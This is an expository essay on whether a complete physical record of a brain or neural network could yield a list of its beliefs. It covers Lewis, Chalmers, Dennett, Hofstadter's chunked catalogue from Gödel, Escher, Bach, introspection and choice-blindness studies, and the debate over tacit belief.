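# Listing a mind's beliefs from its physical state

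## From a complete physical state to a list of beliefs

In everyday life, people explain one another's actions by what they believe and want. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. A physiologist could describe the same walk without mentioning beer, as nerve cells firing, muscles contracting and a hand closing on a handle. Much of the philosophy of mind is about how these two descriptions of the same person are related.

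Suppose someone has a full record of a person's low-level physical state: every neuron, the strength of every connection between neurons, and how each part would respond to any disturbance. The task is to use this record to list what the person believes, in entries of the form "S believes that p". In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of solving for a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether anyone could draw up such a list of beliefs for a brain.

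In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers restates the task for computers. For an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, the input to the task would be the network's structure, weights, momentary activations, inputs and outputs, and history. Chalmers also sketches what a very simple output might look like for a chess-playing system. One line records the goal of winning the game, and another records a judgement, held with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. Engineers can have nearly all of the input for a network, but nobody has the equivalent information for a human brain.

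### Beliefs and what they are about

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true, whether or not one is thinking of it. The word doesn't imply faith or doubt, as "I believe that" often does in ordinary English. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Most people have held the first belief for years without thinking about it.

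A proposition is something true or false that a sentence can express and someone can believe. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so a list in English can record the beliefs of someone who speaks only German. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and his neighbour might fear, doubt or believe the same proposition.

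Listing a mind's beliefs therefore requires identifying attitudes as well as propositions, and finding the right concepts is not enough to identify either. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition could be a goal, part of the system's model of the world, or a supposition.

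On most accounts, belief differs from other attitudes in its causal role. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically produces the belief that the shirt is red. Someone who believes that Q, and that if Q then P, will typically come to believe that P on thinking it over. Someone who wants something and believes that a certain action will bring it about will typically form the intention to act, unless they have a stronger conflicting desire. People also tend to assert what they believe when they speak sincerely. A supposition has only part of this role. A cricket fan can suppose that it is raining, and conclude that in that case the match is off, without taking an umbrella.

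The content of a belief is how it represents the world as being. The belief that the mug is on the desk has the content that the mug is on the desk. Other contents are harder to put into a list entry. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a man called Ralph who sees a suspicious man in a trenchcoat and concludes that the man is a spy. The man is the newly elected mayor, but Ralph would sincerely deny that the mayor is a spy. The list should contain "Ralph believes that the mayor is a spy" if the entry only has to pick out the man whom the belief concerns, but not if it has to capture how Ralph thinks of him.

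Philosophers also disagree about how finely to divide contents. Some identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. But true mathematical propositions hold in every possible world, so on this view the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 and the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1 have the same content and would be one entry on the list. Most philosophers find that absurd, and many prefer propositions that have parts and a structure, much as sentences do. Both questions have to be settled before anyone can count a mind's beliefs.

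### The same machine as voltages, code and chess

A complete physical state and a list of beliefs belong to different levels of description. A level of description is a vocabulary for talking about a system, together with the regularities that show up in that vocabulary. Computers are the clearest example, because people built them with several levels in mind.

A computer playing chess can be described at several levels. An electrical engineer can describe it as a pattern of voltages, with one wire high and its neighbour near zero until the circuit changes both a moment later. A programmer can describe the same activity as machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. One instruction copies a number from memory, and the next compares it with another number and jumps to a different part of the program if the two are equal. An onlooker who knows nothing of electronics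 can describe it as a program that plays chess and has just moved a bishop to cover its queen. Other levels are possible in between. *Marr's Three Levels*, an essay on explanation in cognitive science, gives a similar series for a computer that does accounts, and includes the program's source code in a language such as Lisp or Pascal.

These descriptions are all true at once, and the chess is nothing more than the voltages. The wiring and voltages determine which program is running, but many patterns of voltage are compatible with that program, since small fluctuations make no difference and a quite different chip could run the same code. Describing the machine at a higher level therefore means treating many physical conditions as one. To do that, the list-maker needs a rule that specifies, for example, which range of voltages counts as a 1 and which stretch of memory represents the board.

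The engineers who designed the computer know the rule, but nobody designed the brain, so neuroscientists have to discover its rule without a known answer to check their results against. Jonas and Kording (2017) point out in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that even with complete data on a brain, researchers could not tell whether an algorithm's account of the data was correct. They therefore tested the data-analysis methods of neuroscience on a classic microprocessor, which people already understand at every level.

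### What to look for

A list-maker who understands the higher levels well would still have to decide what counts as a belief there. Philosophers give three main answers, and the list-maker would look for something different under each.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. For example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, stores a representation of that fact in memory, and retrieves it days later while watching a video about molluscs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this view, but they disagree about what the representations are like. Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others think they are more like maps. A representation must also be available for reasoning and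 planning, not just stored in the head. To list a mind's beliefs, a representationalist would look for stored items, then establish what each one represents and whether the rest of the system uses it as a belief.

For dispositionalists, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and think as if it were true. Someone who believes that p will tend to agree when asked, show surprise if p turns out false, and rely on p when making plans. If an alien, Rudolfo, stepped out of a spacecraft and settled down as an American tax lawyer and football fan, it would seem natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knew what was inside his head. Many dispositionalists count private reactions too. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong might never have dared to show it, but would have condemned them in silent inner speech. The Open Encyclopedia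 of Cognitive Science compares belief, on this view, to a personality trait, since a person can be extraverted without having any single internal state that is their extraversion. The list-maker would have to work out from the low-level state how the person would react in a very wide range of circumstances, and then look for patterns in those reactions.

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation attributes to it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance asks what the parts are for and assumes that they work. Someone taking the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the thing and expects it to act rationally on them. A chess computer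 may be too complicated to predict from the design stance, yet fairly easy to predict if one assumes that it wants to defend its queen and believes its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn. Dennett accepts that such a machine, if sophisticated enough, would have beliefs. On this approach, the list-maker tests whole sets of beliefs and desires, rather than single entries, against everything the system does and would do, and keeps the set that makes the best sense of it.

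The choice of view changes what goes on the list. Dennett describes a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early, although its programmers wrote no such instruction, nor anything from which one could quickly derive it. The habit emerges from many other features of the program. Someone searching for stored items will find no belief about the queen to list, while someone searching for patterns of reaction, or for the best overall reading, will find at least a candidate. Few philosophers would say that such a program literally believes it should bring its queen out early, but a person's habits could arise in the same way, and then the disagreement would be about an entry on that person's list.

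### Fixed, listable, computable

Whichever view the list-maker adopts, it is easy to run together three questions about the task.

- Does the low-level state fix the beliefs? It does if no two systems could be in exactly the same state and differ in what they believe. (A philosopher who thinks that beliefs depend partly on a person's surroundings will want to put the surroundings into the state.)
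- Is there a definite list? There is if, for every proposition p, "S believes that p" is simply true or simply false, with no room for choice about where to draw the line or which reading to prefer.
- Could anyone work the list out? They could if some procedure, given the state and a proposition, always returned the right answer after a finite number of steps.

A small machine shows how the answers can differ. Suppose it stores one sentence, "The number of planets is 8", along with some rules of arithmetic and logic, and replies to questions by deriving what it can. Its state determines everything about its replies, including how long each one takes, so an exact duplicate would give the same replies in the same times.

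A list of the machine's beliefs could go on for ever, because the machine will agree that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on. This alone is not a problem, since a single line can state the rule that there are fewer than n planets for every whole number n above 8. Chalmers suggests another way to avoid an endless list, by letting people query the system for the attitudes that interest them.

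A complete physical state can leave it indefinite which propositions belong on the list, because some take time to derive. Dennett has suggested that people believe whatever they could swiftly derive from what they explicitly believe. Suppose the machine is asked whether the number of planets divides 1,000,016 without remainder, and it takes four seconds to reach "yes" (the result is 125,002). The state determines how long the derivation takes, but not whether four seconds counts as swift. Two list-makers who set limits of one second and ten seconds would write different lists while agreeing on every fact about the machine.

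Beliefs can be indefinite because of rival interpretations as well as blurred edges. Dennett and Davidson both think that two incompatible interpretations of a person can sometimes be equally good, with nothing further to decide between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the arguments. This kind of indefiniteness is also compatible with the physical state fixing the beliefs, since, as Lewis noted, both interpretations would be equally available for an exact duplicate.

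We can give the list a sharp boundary by counting the machine as believing whatever it would eventually agree to with unlimited time and memory. Every proposition is then either on the list or off it, but if the machine's rules are rich enough, no procedure can always determine which. If the machine hasn't yet agreed to a proposition, waiting longer can't establish that it never will. This is a form of the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no single procedure solves it for every program. If one did, a programmer could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite, running for ever if the prediction was that it would stop and stopping if the prediction was that it would run for ever. Chalmers mentions the halting problem as a possible limit on deriving attitudes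 from computational facts. It would be a limit only if what a system believes sometimes depends on whether a computation stops, which remains an open question.

Actual machines have finite memories, so in principle someone could wait long enough to find out whether a machine will ever stop. A closed machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n different states, so if it has not stopped after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. But even a small memory can make the wait impractical. With 300 bits, about enough for half a line of text, it could take roughly 2 × 10^90 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

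In practice, nobody has a complete physical record of a brain or a complete theory of which physical conditions give a state its content. Lewis set aside the limits of real investigators because he wanted to know how the physical facts determine the beliefs, whether or not anyone could discover them.

The work has a fairly natural order. The list-maker first has to decide what to include, because people believe so much that they have never thought about. Many beliefs show only in certain moods or company, so the list has to record the circumstances too. The next step is to group low-level states into larger units that could have content. The list-maker can then look for beliefs as separate items and, where none turn up, assign beliefs to the system as a whole. After that, the list-maker has to add the person's surroundings and history, because two identical brains in different places might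 have beliefs about different things. The last step is to check the list, preferably against something other than the method that produced it.

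## Hofstadter's proposal for a catalogue of a brain

Hofstadter takes up the task in Chapter XII of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in the sections from "ASU's" to "Potential Beliefs, Potential Symbols". He thinks that an outsider could in principle describe a brain in terms of thoughts and beliefs instead of neurons. But he concludes that the description would have to record which beliefs a person is likely to have in which circumstances, rather than simply list beliefs.

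Hofstadter reaches this proposal by asking what two minds could have in common. No two people have matching sets of neurons, so if their minds are alike, the likeness has to be at a higher level. William W. Davis, an early reviewer of the book, reads Hofstadter as suggesting that we could compare brains by their symbols and by how those symbols trigger one another.

### Symbols, roads and trips

A symbol, in Hofstadter's sense, is a pattern of brain activity that stands for a concept and can trigger other symbols. Seeing a dog activates the symbol for dogs, which may then activate the symbols for barking, leads, or a neighbour's terrier. Nenu (2022) explains in *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* that Hofstadter takes symbols to be bundles of neurons that fire together in specific patterns. A symbol can be more or less active, depending on how its neurons are firing, and symbols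 overlap without clear edges. Hofstadter deliberately leaves the other physical details vague.

To show how a mind could consist of such things, Hofstadter invents a game. The player gets a map of the United States that shows only mountains, rivers and lakes, and has to add the cities, roads, parks and airports from memory. Where memory runs out, the player makes up towns and roads that suit the region. Hofstadter calls the finished map the player's "Alternative Structure of the Union", or ASU. Someone who grew up in Ohio will get Ohio nearly right and invent most of Nevada. Two players' maps will probably match on Chicago and the main highways but differ on almost every village.

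The ASU represents a mind. Its cities and towns are symbols, its roads are the paths along which one symbol can trigger another, and a trip is a thought. Hofstadter admits that the comparison is inexact in one respect, because a thought that someone has often enough can become a concept of its own, as if a popular trip had become a town. A first-time home buyer has to work through what a mortgage is step by step, but a few years later "mortgage" is a single idea from which other thoughts can start.

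On this picture, knowledge consists of the routes that a traveller takes routinely and can rely on. Beliefs shade into knowledge. Their routes are also reliable, but the traveller gives them up more readily if, say, a bridge is out. Fancies and absurdities are long detours, like going from New York to nearby Newark via Maine and Texas. Each leg of the detour is still an ordinary road, so even the oddest thoughts are made of ordinary ones. For example, someone who imagines a cow jumping over the moon uses what they know about cows, jumping and the moon.

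However, the reliability of a route is a doubtful test of belief. Many people go straight from "Sherlock Holmes" to "Baker Street" without believing that a detective of that name lived there. The map also shows only which concepts lead to which, and Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* showed that this isn't enough to identify a belief.

### Why an outsider could read a brain

Hofstadter imagines a reader who can see what all of a person's neurons are doing, and asks whether that reader could work out what the person is thinking. Programmers looking for a fault sometimes print out a memory dump, which is the entire contents of a computer's memory at one moment. Someone reading it number by number might not be able to tell whether the program was playing chess or sorting addresses. A full record of a brain would present the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

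Hofstadter believes such a catalogue is possible in principle, because people already do something like it for themselves. A woman asked what she is thinking about may say "my sister's wedding" with no idea which of her neurons are firing. Hofstadter adapts Descartes to describe this: "I think, therefore I have no access to the level where I sum", a pun on the Latin for "I am". Yet her answer correctly describes her brain's activity at the level of symbols, so something in her brain must have translated the firing of neurons into a statement about a wedding. An outsider with a complete record would have all the information her brain used, and so could arrive at the same description.

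This is an argument that a description exists, but it gives the outsider no method for finding one. The outsider could still use the record to compute what the woman would say if someone asked her. (Hofstadter later wrote a dialogue about a book that records Einstein's whole brain and can be used to compute his answers.) But the calculation wouldn't identify which neurons make up her symbol for weddings, and its results would be no more accurate than her own answers.

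Davis's main complaint is that the book gives no method for producing the description that links neurons to symbols. He also finds more metaphors than argued conclusions in it. Hofstadter suggests an intermediate level of "signals" between neurons and symbols. He concedes that a description at the level of neurons loses what the thoughts are about, while a description at the level of thoughts loses the precision of the lower level. Four decades later, Nenu makes a similar point about the "self-symbol", the symbol that stands for the person whose brain it is. The logician Kurt Gödel left full instructions for constructing the mathematical sentence on which his most famous proof depends, but Hofstadter left none for constructing a self-symbol out of neurons.

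### How often people are wrong about their own minds

Hofstadter's argument relies on people being able to say what they are thinking, but psychologists have repeatedly found people who were confidently wrong about their own minds.

The classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried glance at the interviewer.

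In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the relevant pair raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

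Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that bears more directly on belief. High-school students gave their opinions on busing, the policy of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed it in groups of three students who shared the same view and a fourth who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued persistently against it. Most of those who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing from the start.

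Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, used a card trick to get people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, then asked participants why they had chosen it. In the group's first study, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In a follow-up, 80 people each judged 15 pairs, three of them with a swap, and noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Those who missed a swap readily gave reasons. One participant, explaining the choice of a face they had rejected moments earlier, said they liked big eyes. The researchers compared the wording of 163 such explanations with that of 228 explanations of real choices and found very few differences.

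The researchers call this effect choice blindness, and its size varies a good deal with the task. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people detected 34.4% of the swaps when the faces were neutral and 17.8% when they were sad. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the changes made to their ratings. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the 161 questionnaire answers that experimenters had altered, but 72% of participants left at least one uncorrected.

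According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a study that measured people's pupils as well as their behaviour, many participants detect the swap even when they don't report it. That should encourage anyone hoping to work from a physical record, because the record could show that a person had detected the swap even if they never mentioned it.

Hofstadter's best defence comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who distinguish the contents of a mind from the processes that produce them and are sceptical only about people's knowledge of the processes. They accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, and that people know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. A shopper who says that the right-hand stockings are the best is correct that she judges them so, even though she is wrong about why. Hofstadter's argument depends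 only on her being correct about the judgement. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in the stocking case on related grounds, arguing that sceptics have mistaken what introspection is supposed to be about.

People may not be as bad at reporting processes as the stocking experiment suggests, either. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* covers choices between options that differ in several respects, such as flats with different rents, sizes and locations. The researchers inferred from each person's choices how much weight they gave each respect, and compared this with what the person said. The average correlation was between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study. Between a third and a half of participants also described the method they had used fully correctly, two to three times as many as guessing would produce. The researchers add that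 this holds for the controlled settings they tested.

The distinction between content and process doesn't explain all the evidence, because people also make mistakes about content. The students who changed their minds about busing were wrong about their earlier opinion, and people who accept a rejected face as their favourite are wrong about which face they chose. But those mistakes concern what someone thought two weeks or a few seconds ago, and Hofstadter's argument is about what a person is thinking now. If people's reports of their current thoughts are often right, brains do produce correct descriptions from neurons, and his argument holds. An outsider who only computes what the person would say has a weaker method, because the resulting list would contain all the person's mistakes about themselves.

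### Why two lists of thoughts won't do

Even a perfect reading of the active symbols would miss the beliefs the woman isn't thinking about while her mind is on the wedding. An obvious way to cover those beliefs would be to make two lists, one of the thoughts that could occur in her brain and one of the thoughts that couldn't.

However, hardly anything would go on the second list, because in an ASU a traveller can get from any town to any other by some route, however roundabout. Nobody would take some of these routes without a guide, but people follow such routes in thought all the time when they talk or read. Anyone who reads that the Bank of England has hired a purple giraffe, for example, has a thought that they would almost certainly never have had otherwise. A list of a person's possible thoughts would therefore include nearly everything that the person could understand, and it would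 be nearly the same for their neighbours.

People differ in how strongly they resist a given thought. One man goes from "election" to "fraud" without any prompting, while his sister gets there only after an hour of argument and has changed her mind again by the morning. The roads are the same in both brains, but she finds one of them much harder going. Putting "the election was fraudulent" on the list of possible thoughts for both of them would hide the difference that matters. (There is also a problem from mathematical logic, which Hofstadter discusses earlier in the book: being able to list everything in a collection doesn't guarantee being able to list everything outside it.)

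Restricting the list to thoughts that come easily raises another problem, because people easily come to believe conflicting things. A nervous flyer will sincerely say at her desk that flying is safer than driving, but in heavy turbulence she is convinced that the plane is about to crash. A full description of her should include both beliefs and the circumstances that bring them out, since otherwise she would seem to contradict herself. Philosophers have since proposed "access tables", which pair each kind of prompt with the information a person can draw on in response.

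The catalogue must then describe the circumstances too, and a complete physical description of them would be useless. It would have to include every ripple of air around the plane and every photon reaching the passenger's eyes, and no such situation would ever occur twice. A usable entry needs a description like "in heavy turbulence", which covers an enormous number of physically different situations. Hofstadter calls treating many low-level parts as one higher-level unit "chunking", and he concludes that the circumstances need chunking as much as the brain does.

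Hofstadter finally proposes a probabilistic catalogue, which would list the beliefs most likely to arise and the symbols most likely to become active in various sets of reasonably likely circumstances, with the circumstances described at a chunked level. He says that listing a person's beliefs without mentioning circumstances is as silly as describing the children a person might have without mentioning the other parent. The person's genes narrow down the possibilities, but they can't settle whether a child will have red hair if that also depends on the other parent.

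The same goes for a list of the person's symbols. People can always form new concepts out of old ones, so one could say that the symbols for those future concepts already lie dormant in the brain. Hofstadter thinks "dormant" is misleading for symbols that will almost certainly never become active. He asks readers to consider all the dormant dreams that would have to be in their heads while they are awake, and whether any procedure could separate the themes a person might dream about from those they never could.

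### The Crab at the concert

One character in the dialogues between the book's chapters is a music-loving Crab. A piece of music may thrill him or leave him numb. His brain is capable of both reactions, so a catalogue entry for either must include the circumstances in which it occurs.

Hofstadter gives no figures, but a rule added here as an illustration shows how the entry might work. Suppose that each route in the Crab's brain has a resistance r, and that the chance of his taking the route is proportional to exp(−r), which is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −r. The higher the resistance, the lower the chance. Let the route to a thrill have resistance 3 and the route to numbness resistance 1. The chance of a thrill is then

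exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−1)) = 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.368) = 0.119.

If an enthusiastic friend listens with him, and this lowers the resistance of the route to a thrill from 3 to 0, the chance of a thrill rises to 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.731. An indifferent companion leaves it at 0.119.

The catalogue might have a single entry for "a listener is present", without distinguishing between the two companions. If 40% of the Crab's listeners are enthusiastic and 60% are indifferent, that entry should give the chance of a thrill as 0.4 × 0.731 + 0.6 × 0.119, which is 0.364.

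These probabilities don't require any randomness in the Crab's brain. If an enthusiastic listener always gave him a thrill and an indifferent one never did, his reaction would be fully determined by who was in the room. The entry for "a listener is present" would still be 0.4, because those words don't specify which kind of listener it is. The 0.119 and 0.731 could likewise reflect unspecified factors, such as his mood or how recently he last heard the piece. Hofstadter had already noted in Chapter X that chunked descriptions give up determinism in return for simplicity. For example, people can't predict exactly how a friend will take a joke, though they know that a laugh or a groan is more likely than a burst of tears.

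The figures also show that a catalogue entry depends on the mixture of situations its wording covers, as well as on the person's brain. If the Crab moved to a town where 80% of listeners were enthusiastic, the entry for "a listener is present" would rise from 0.364 to 0.609 without any change in him. Separate entries for enthusiastic and indifferent listeners would fix this problem, but each would still cover many situations, some more common than others.

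### Models of friends

People already keep rough catalogues of this kind for those they know well. Hofstadter remarks that a person's model of a friend is a chunked description of the friend's brain. Someone may know that a friend will be cross about a late arrival but forgiving if the train was to blame, and that on bad days she thinks her colleagues dislike her. These expectations link beliefs and moods to broadly described circumstances, with a rough sense of how likely each is. People form them through years of watching and talking, without needing to know anything about neurons. The expectations therefore show that a chunked description of a brain can be useful, but not how to derive one from a physical record.

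Hofstadter takes the idea much further in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), which he wrote after the sudden death of his wife, Carol, in 1993. He argues that people who are very close come to have coarse copies of each other's selves in their own brains. On this view, a person's model of a friend not only describes the friend but also, to a small degree, runs the friend's own way of thinking. *Going loopy over consciousness*, a Physics World review that finds the book ultimately unconvincing, identifies one person thinking inside another's brain as one of the book's themes.

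If Hofstadter is right about this, a description of a mind could take the form of a working model as well as a catalogue on paper. A working model can respond to circumstances that nobody thought to list. A widower, for example, may know at once what his wife would have said about something that happened after her death. But his model of her runs on his brain and draws on his own memories and habits, so it will get some of her reactions wrong, and he may not be able to tell which.

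### Words the proposal leaves open

Hofstadter never says what makes a circumstance "reasonable" or "likely", though the catalogue's contents depend on both words. Likely circumstances for a trawlerman differ from those for an accountant, so the compiler would need to know something about the person's life before deciding whether to include anything about storms at sea. A strict cut-off for likelihood would also leave out unlikely events, which can be the most revealing. Most people will never have to decide whether to run into a burning house, but what someone would believe about the danger at that moment may be among the more important facts about them.

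"Likely" also has to apply to beliefs, and again Hofstadter doesn't say how probable a belief must be to count. If the Crab's chance of a thrill is 0.119, a catalogue of only the most likely reactions would omit it, while one that included everything above one in ten would list it. Printing every probability would avoid the choice, but the catalogue would again become an endless list of thoughts that are possible but hardly ever occur.

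Hofstadter also does not specify the language of the catalogue. The wording of the circumstances changes the numbers, as it did with the Crab's listeners, and the wording of the beliefs raises a similar difficulty. Just as an ASU contains invented towns that appear on nobody else's map, a brain may contain symbols for which no common language has a word. For instance, an experienced chess player may recognise an arrangement of pieces at a glance and think of it as one thing, while an entry in English would have to describe it square by square.

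## Deciding what to list: stored beliefs, implied beliefs and possible thoughts

A person has only a few thoughts at a time, but she remembers a great deal and believes many more things that she has never put into words. She could also have countless other thoughts but never will. The list-maker has to decide how much of this to include before deciding how to word it.

### Thoughts of the moment

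The shortest list would contain only occurrent beliefs, the ones active in thought now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this occurrently only when it comes to mind, which is rare and perhaps happens only when a colleague walks past wearing one. A list of Harry's occurrent beliefs at a given moment might be only a few lines long, and it would be fairly easy to check because he can often say what he is thinking.

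Like a reading of Hofstadter's active symbols, the postcard would miss whatever Harry wasn't thinking about, such as the fact that he has a brother. It would be blank during dreamless sleep, and it wouldn't explain most of what he does. For example, he drives home on the left because he believes that people in Britain drive on the left, even though he isn't thinking about it.

Even among the thoughts someone has at a single moment, it is unclear which are beliefs, since people can understand a claim without accepting it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two theories of what happens when someone meets a new claim. On the "Cartesian" theory, she can accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. On the "Spinozan" theory, she accepts it automatically and can reject it only afterwards, with effort and attention. If the Spinozan theory is right, anyone who reads that the Bank of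 England has hired a purple giraffe believes it for an instant, and a list of her beliefs at that instant should include it.

### Memories

Listing stored beliefs, those held individually in memory, would fill many of the gaps. Harry's belief about his brother would stay on the list while Harry was asleep. The list would be far longer but still finite, because a brain has only finitely many parts in which to store anything.

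The number of entries would depend on what the list-maker counts. Some philosophers and psychologists think that memory consists of separate fragments, and that a person can have copies of the same belief in several of them. For example, a man may have stored his office's address twice, once with his memories of the commute and once with the details he gives to couriers. When the office moves, he updates the first copy but not the second, so he takes the right train to work and then has a parcel sent to the old building. Before the move, a list of what he believed needed one entry for the address, while a list of stored items needed two. After the move, the two items conflict. (Many philosophers doubt that people store beliefs as separate items at all.)

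### Zebras and beer

In an example from Dennett, a woman who is asked whether zebras in the wild wear overcoats says no at once, although she has probably never considered the question. Most people would agree just as quickly that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, or that 10,003 is greater than 7. Philosophers call these tacit beliefs, which a person has without ever having thought or stored them.

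The main reason to list tacit beliefs is that they help explain what people do and what surprises them. A photographer who travels to Kenya to photograph zebras' stripes is relying on the zebras not wearing coats. She would be astonished to find a herd in coats, and a list of only her stored beliefs might not explain why.

However, tacit beliefs are extremely numerous. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She would accept infinitely many claims about the number of bottles, just as the machine would about the number of planets. Even without the claims that involve large numbers, a great many remain, because her beliefs can also vary in the beer's brand, price, location, type of container and how long it has been there. Nine such features with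 ten possible values each give a billion closely related beliefs. If Cynthia had stored even 1% of them separately, she would have ten million stored items about the beer.

Dennett's idea that people believe whatever they could quickly derive offers a way around this. The philosopher Hartry Field made a similar suggestion in the late 1970s. Cynthia would need to store only a small core of beliefs, which might include "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door". Since she knows that Lucky Lager is a beer and that the door is part of the fridge, she tacitly believes there are four bottles of beer in the fridge. The list-maker could then write down the core and add a rule for deriving the rest.

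Philosophers who think that internal representations are like maps have another answer. A single map of the solar system shows that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10 and fewer than 11, without a separate mark for each fact. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the route to it from the nearest oasis. But a map may represent too much. Someone can believe that there are lakes east of the mountain without having any belief about how many, whereas it is hard to draw the lakes without drawing a particular number of them.

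### What counts as obvious

A physical record doesn't settle how quick a derivation has to be, as in the example of the machine that took four seconds over a division. Field recognised that there is no sharp limit, as did William Lycan in his essay "Tacit Belief" (1986). What is obvious also varies from person to person. A chess master may see at a glance that a position is lost, while a beginner who knows the same rules needs an hour. A list-maker with a full physical record could allow for this by setting a different time limit for each person.

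A time limit isn't enough if the rule covers whatever follows obviously from something the person believes. The obvious consequences of tacit beliefs would then count as beliefs too, and so would the obvious consequences of those. Each line of a carefully written mathematical proof follows obviously from earlier ones, so anyone who believed the axioms would count as believing the theorem, even if they had never seen the proof.

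The rule can therefore cover only what follows obviously from the stored core, so the list-maker must know exactly what the core contains. Cynthia may have stored only that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge and be able to derive that there is beer, or she may have stored both. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could find out which. An experimenter might time her answers to questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, but any difference could reflect how long she takes to process the words. Activity in brain regions associated with inference would be just as hard to interpret. He adds that people don't make this distinction when they describe one another's beliefs, and that doing so would serve no practical purpose. A complete physical record would be much better evidence than reaction times, but it would settle the question only if Cynthia's brain stored beliefs as separate items.

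Counting everything a person can quickly derive as a belief also lets in too much. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Schwitzgebel argues that until they do the sum, most people who know the rule don't believe this about 112 and are only disposed to believe it.

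Robert Audi's 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" distinguishes having a belief without thinking about it from being disposed to form one. A person who has a belief but isn't thinking about it is roughly like cooked spaghetti, which is flexible even when nobody is bending it. A person who hasn't yet done the sum about 112 is like dry spaghetti, which becomes flexible only if someone boils it. A man telling a story at dinner may agree that he is talking too loudly as soon as his wife asks, but if he had believed it before she asked, he would probably have lowered his voice.

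The example of the dinner guest suggests listing a proposition only if it affects what the person does or expects before anyone mentions it. The photographer's belief about zebras passes this test, and the proposition that the man is talking too loudly fails. But the test gives no clear answer for the many propositions that have never made a difference to someone's life. Most people have never done anything that depended on 10,003 being greater than 7, yet it seems odd to say that they didn't believe it until someone asked.

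### Believing everything that follows

The list-maker could avoid drawing a line by including every logical consequence of the core. The list would then be what logicians call closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members. Theories that assume people's knowledge is closed in this way attribute "logical omniscience" to them. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2012) treats this as a question about how much computation is required.

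Nobody's beliefs are closed in this way. If p is true, then "p or q" is true for any q. So if Cynthia's beliefs were closed, she would believe that there is beer in the fridge or Napoleon was Belgian, that there is beer in the fridge or some quarks are charmed, and so on for every other proposition, including those she lacks the concepts to understand.

Closure would also give people beliefs about things they had yet to discover. In 1977, *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit number and offered $100 to any reader who could use its two prime factors to decode a message. The factors follow from rules of arithmetic that every reader knew, so closure implies that every reader already believed that those two numbers were the factors. But nobody found them until 1994, when hundreds of volunteers searched by computer.

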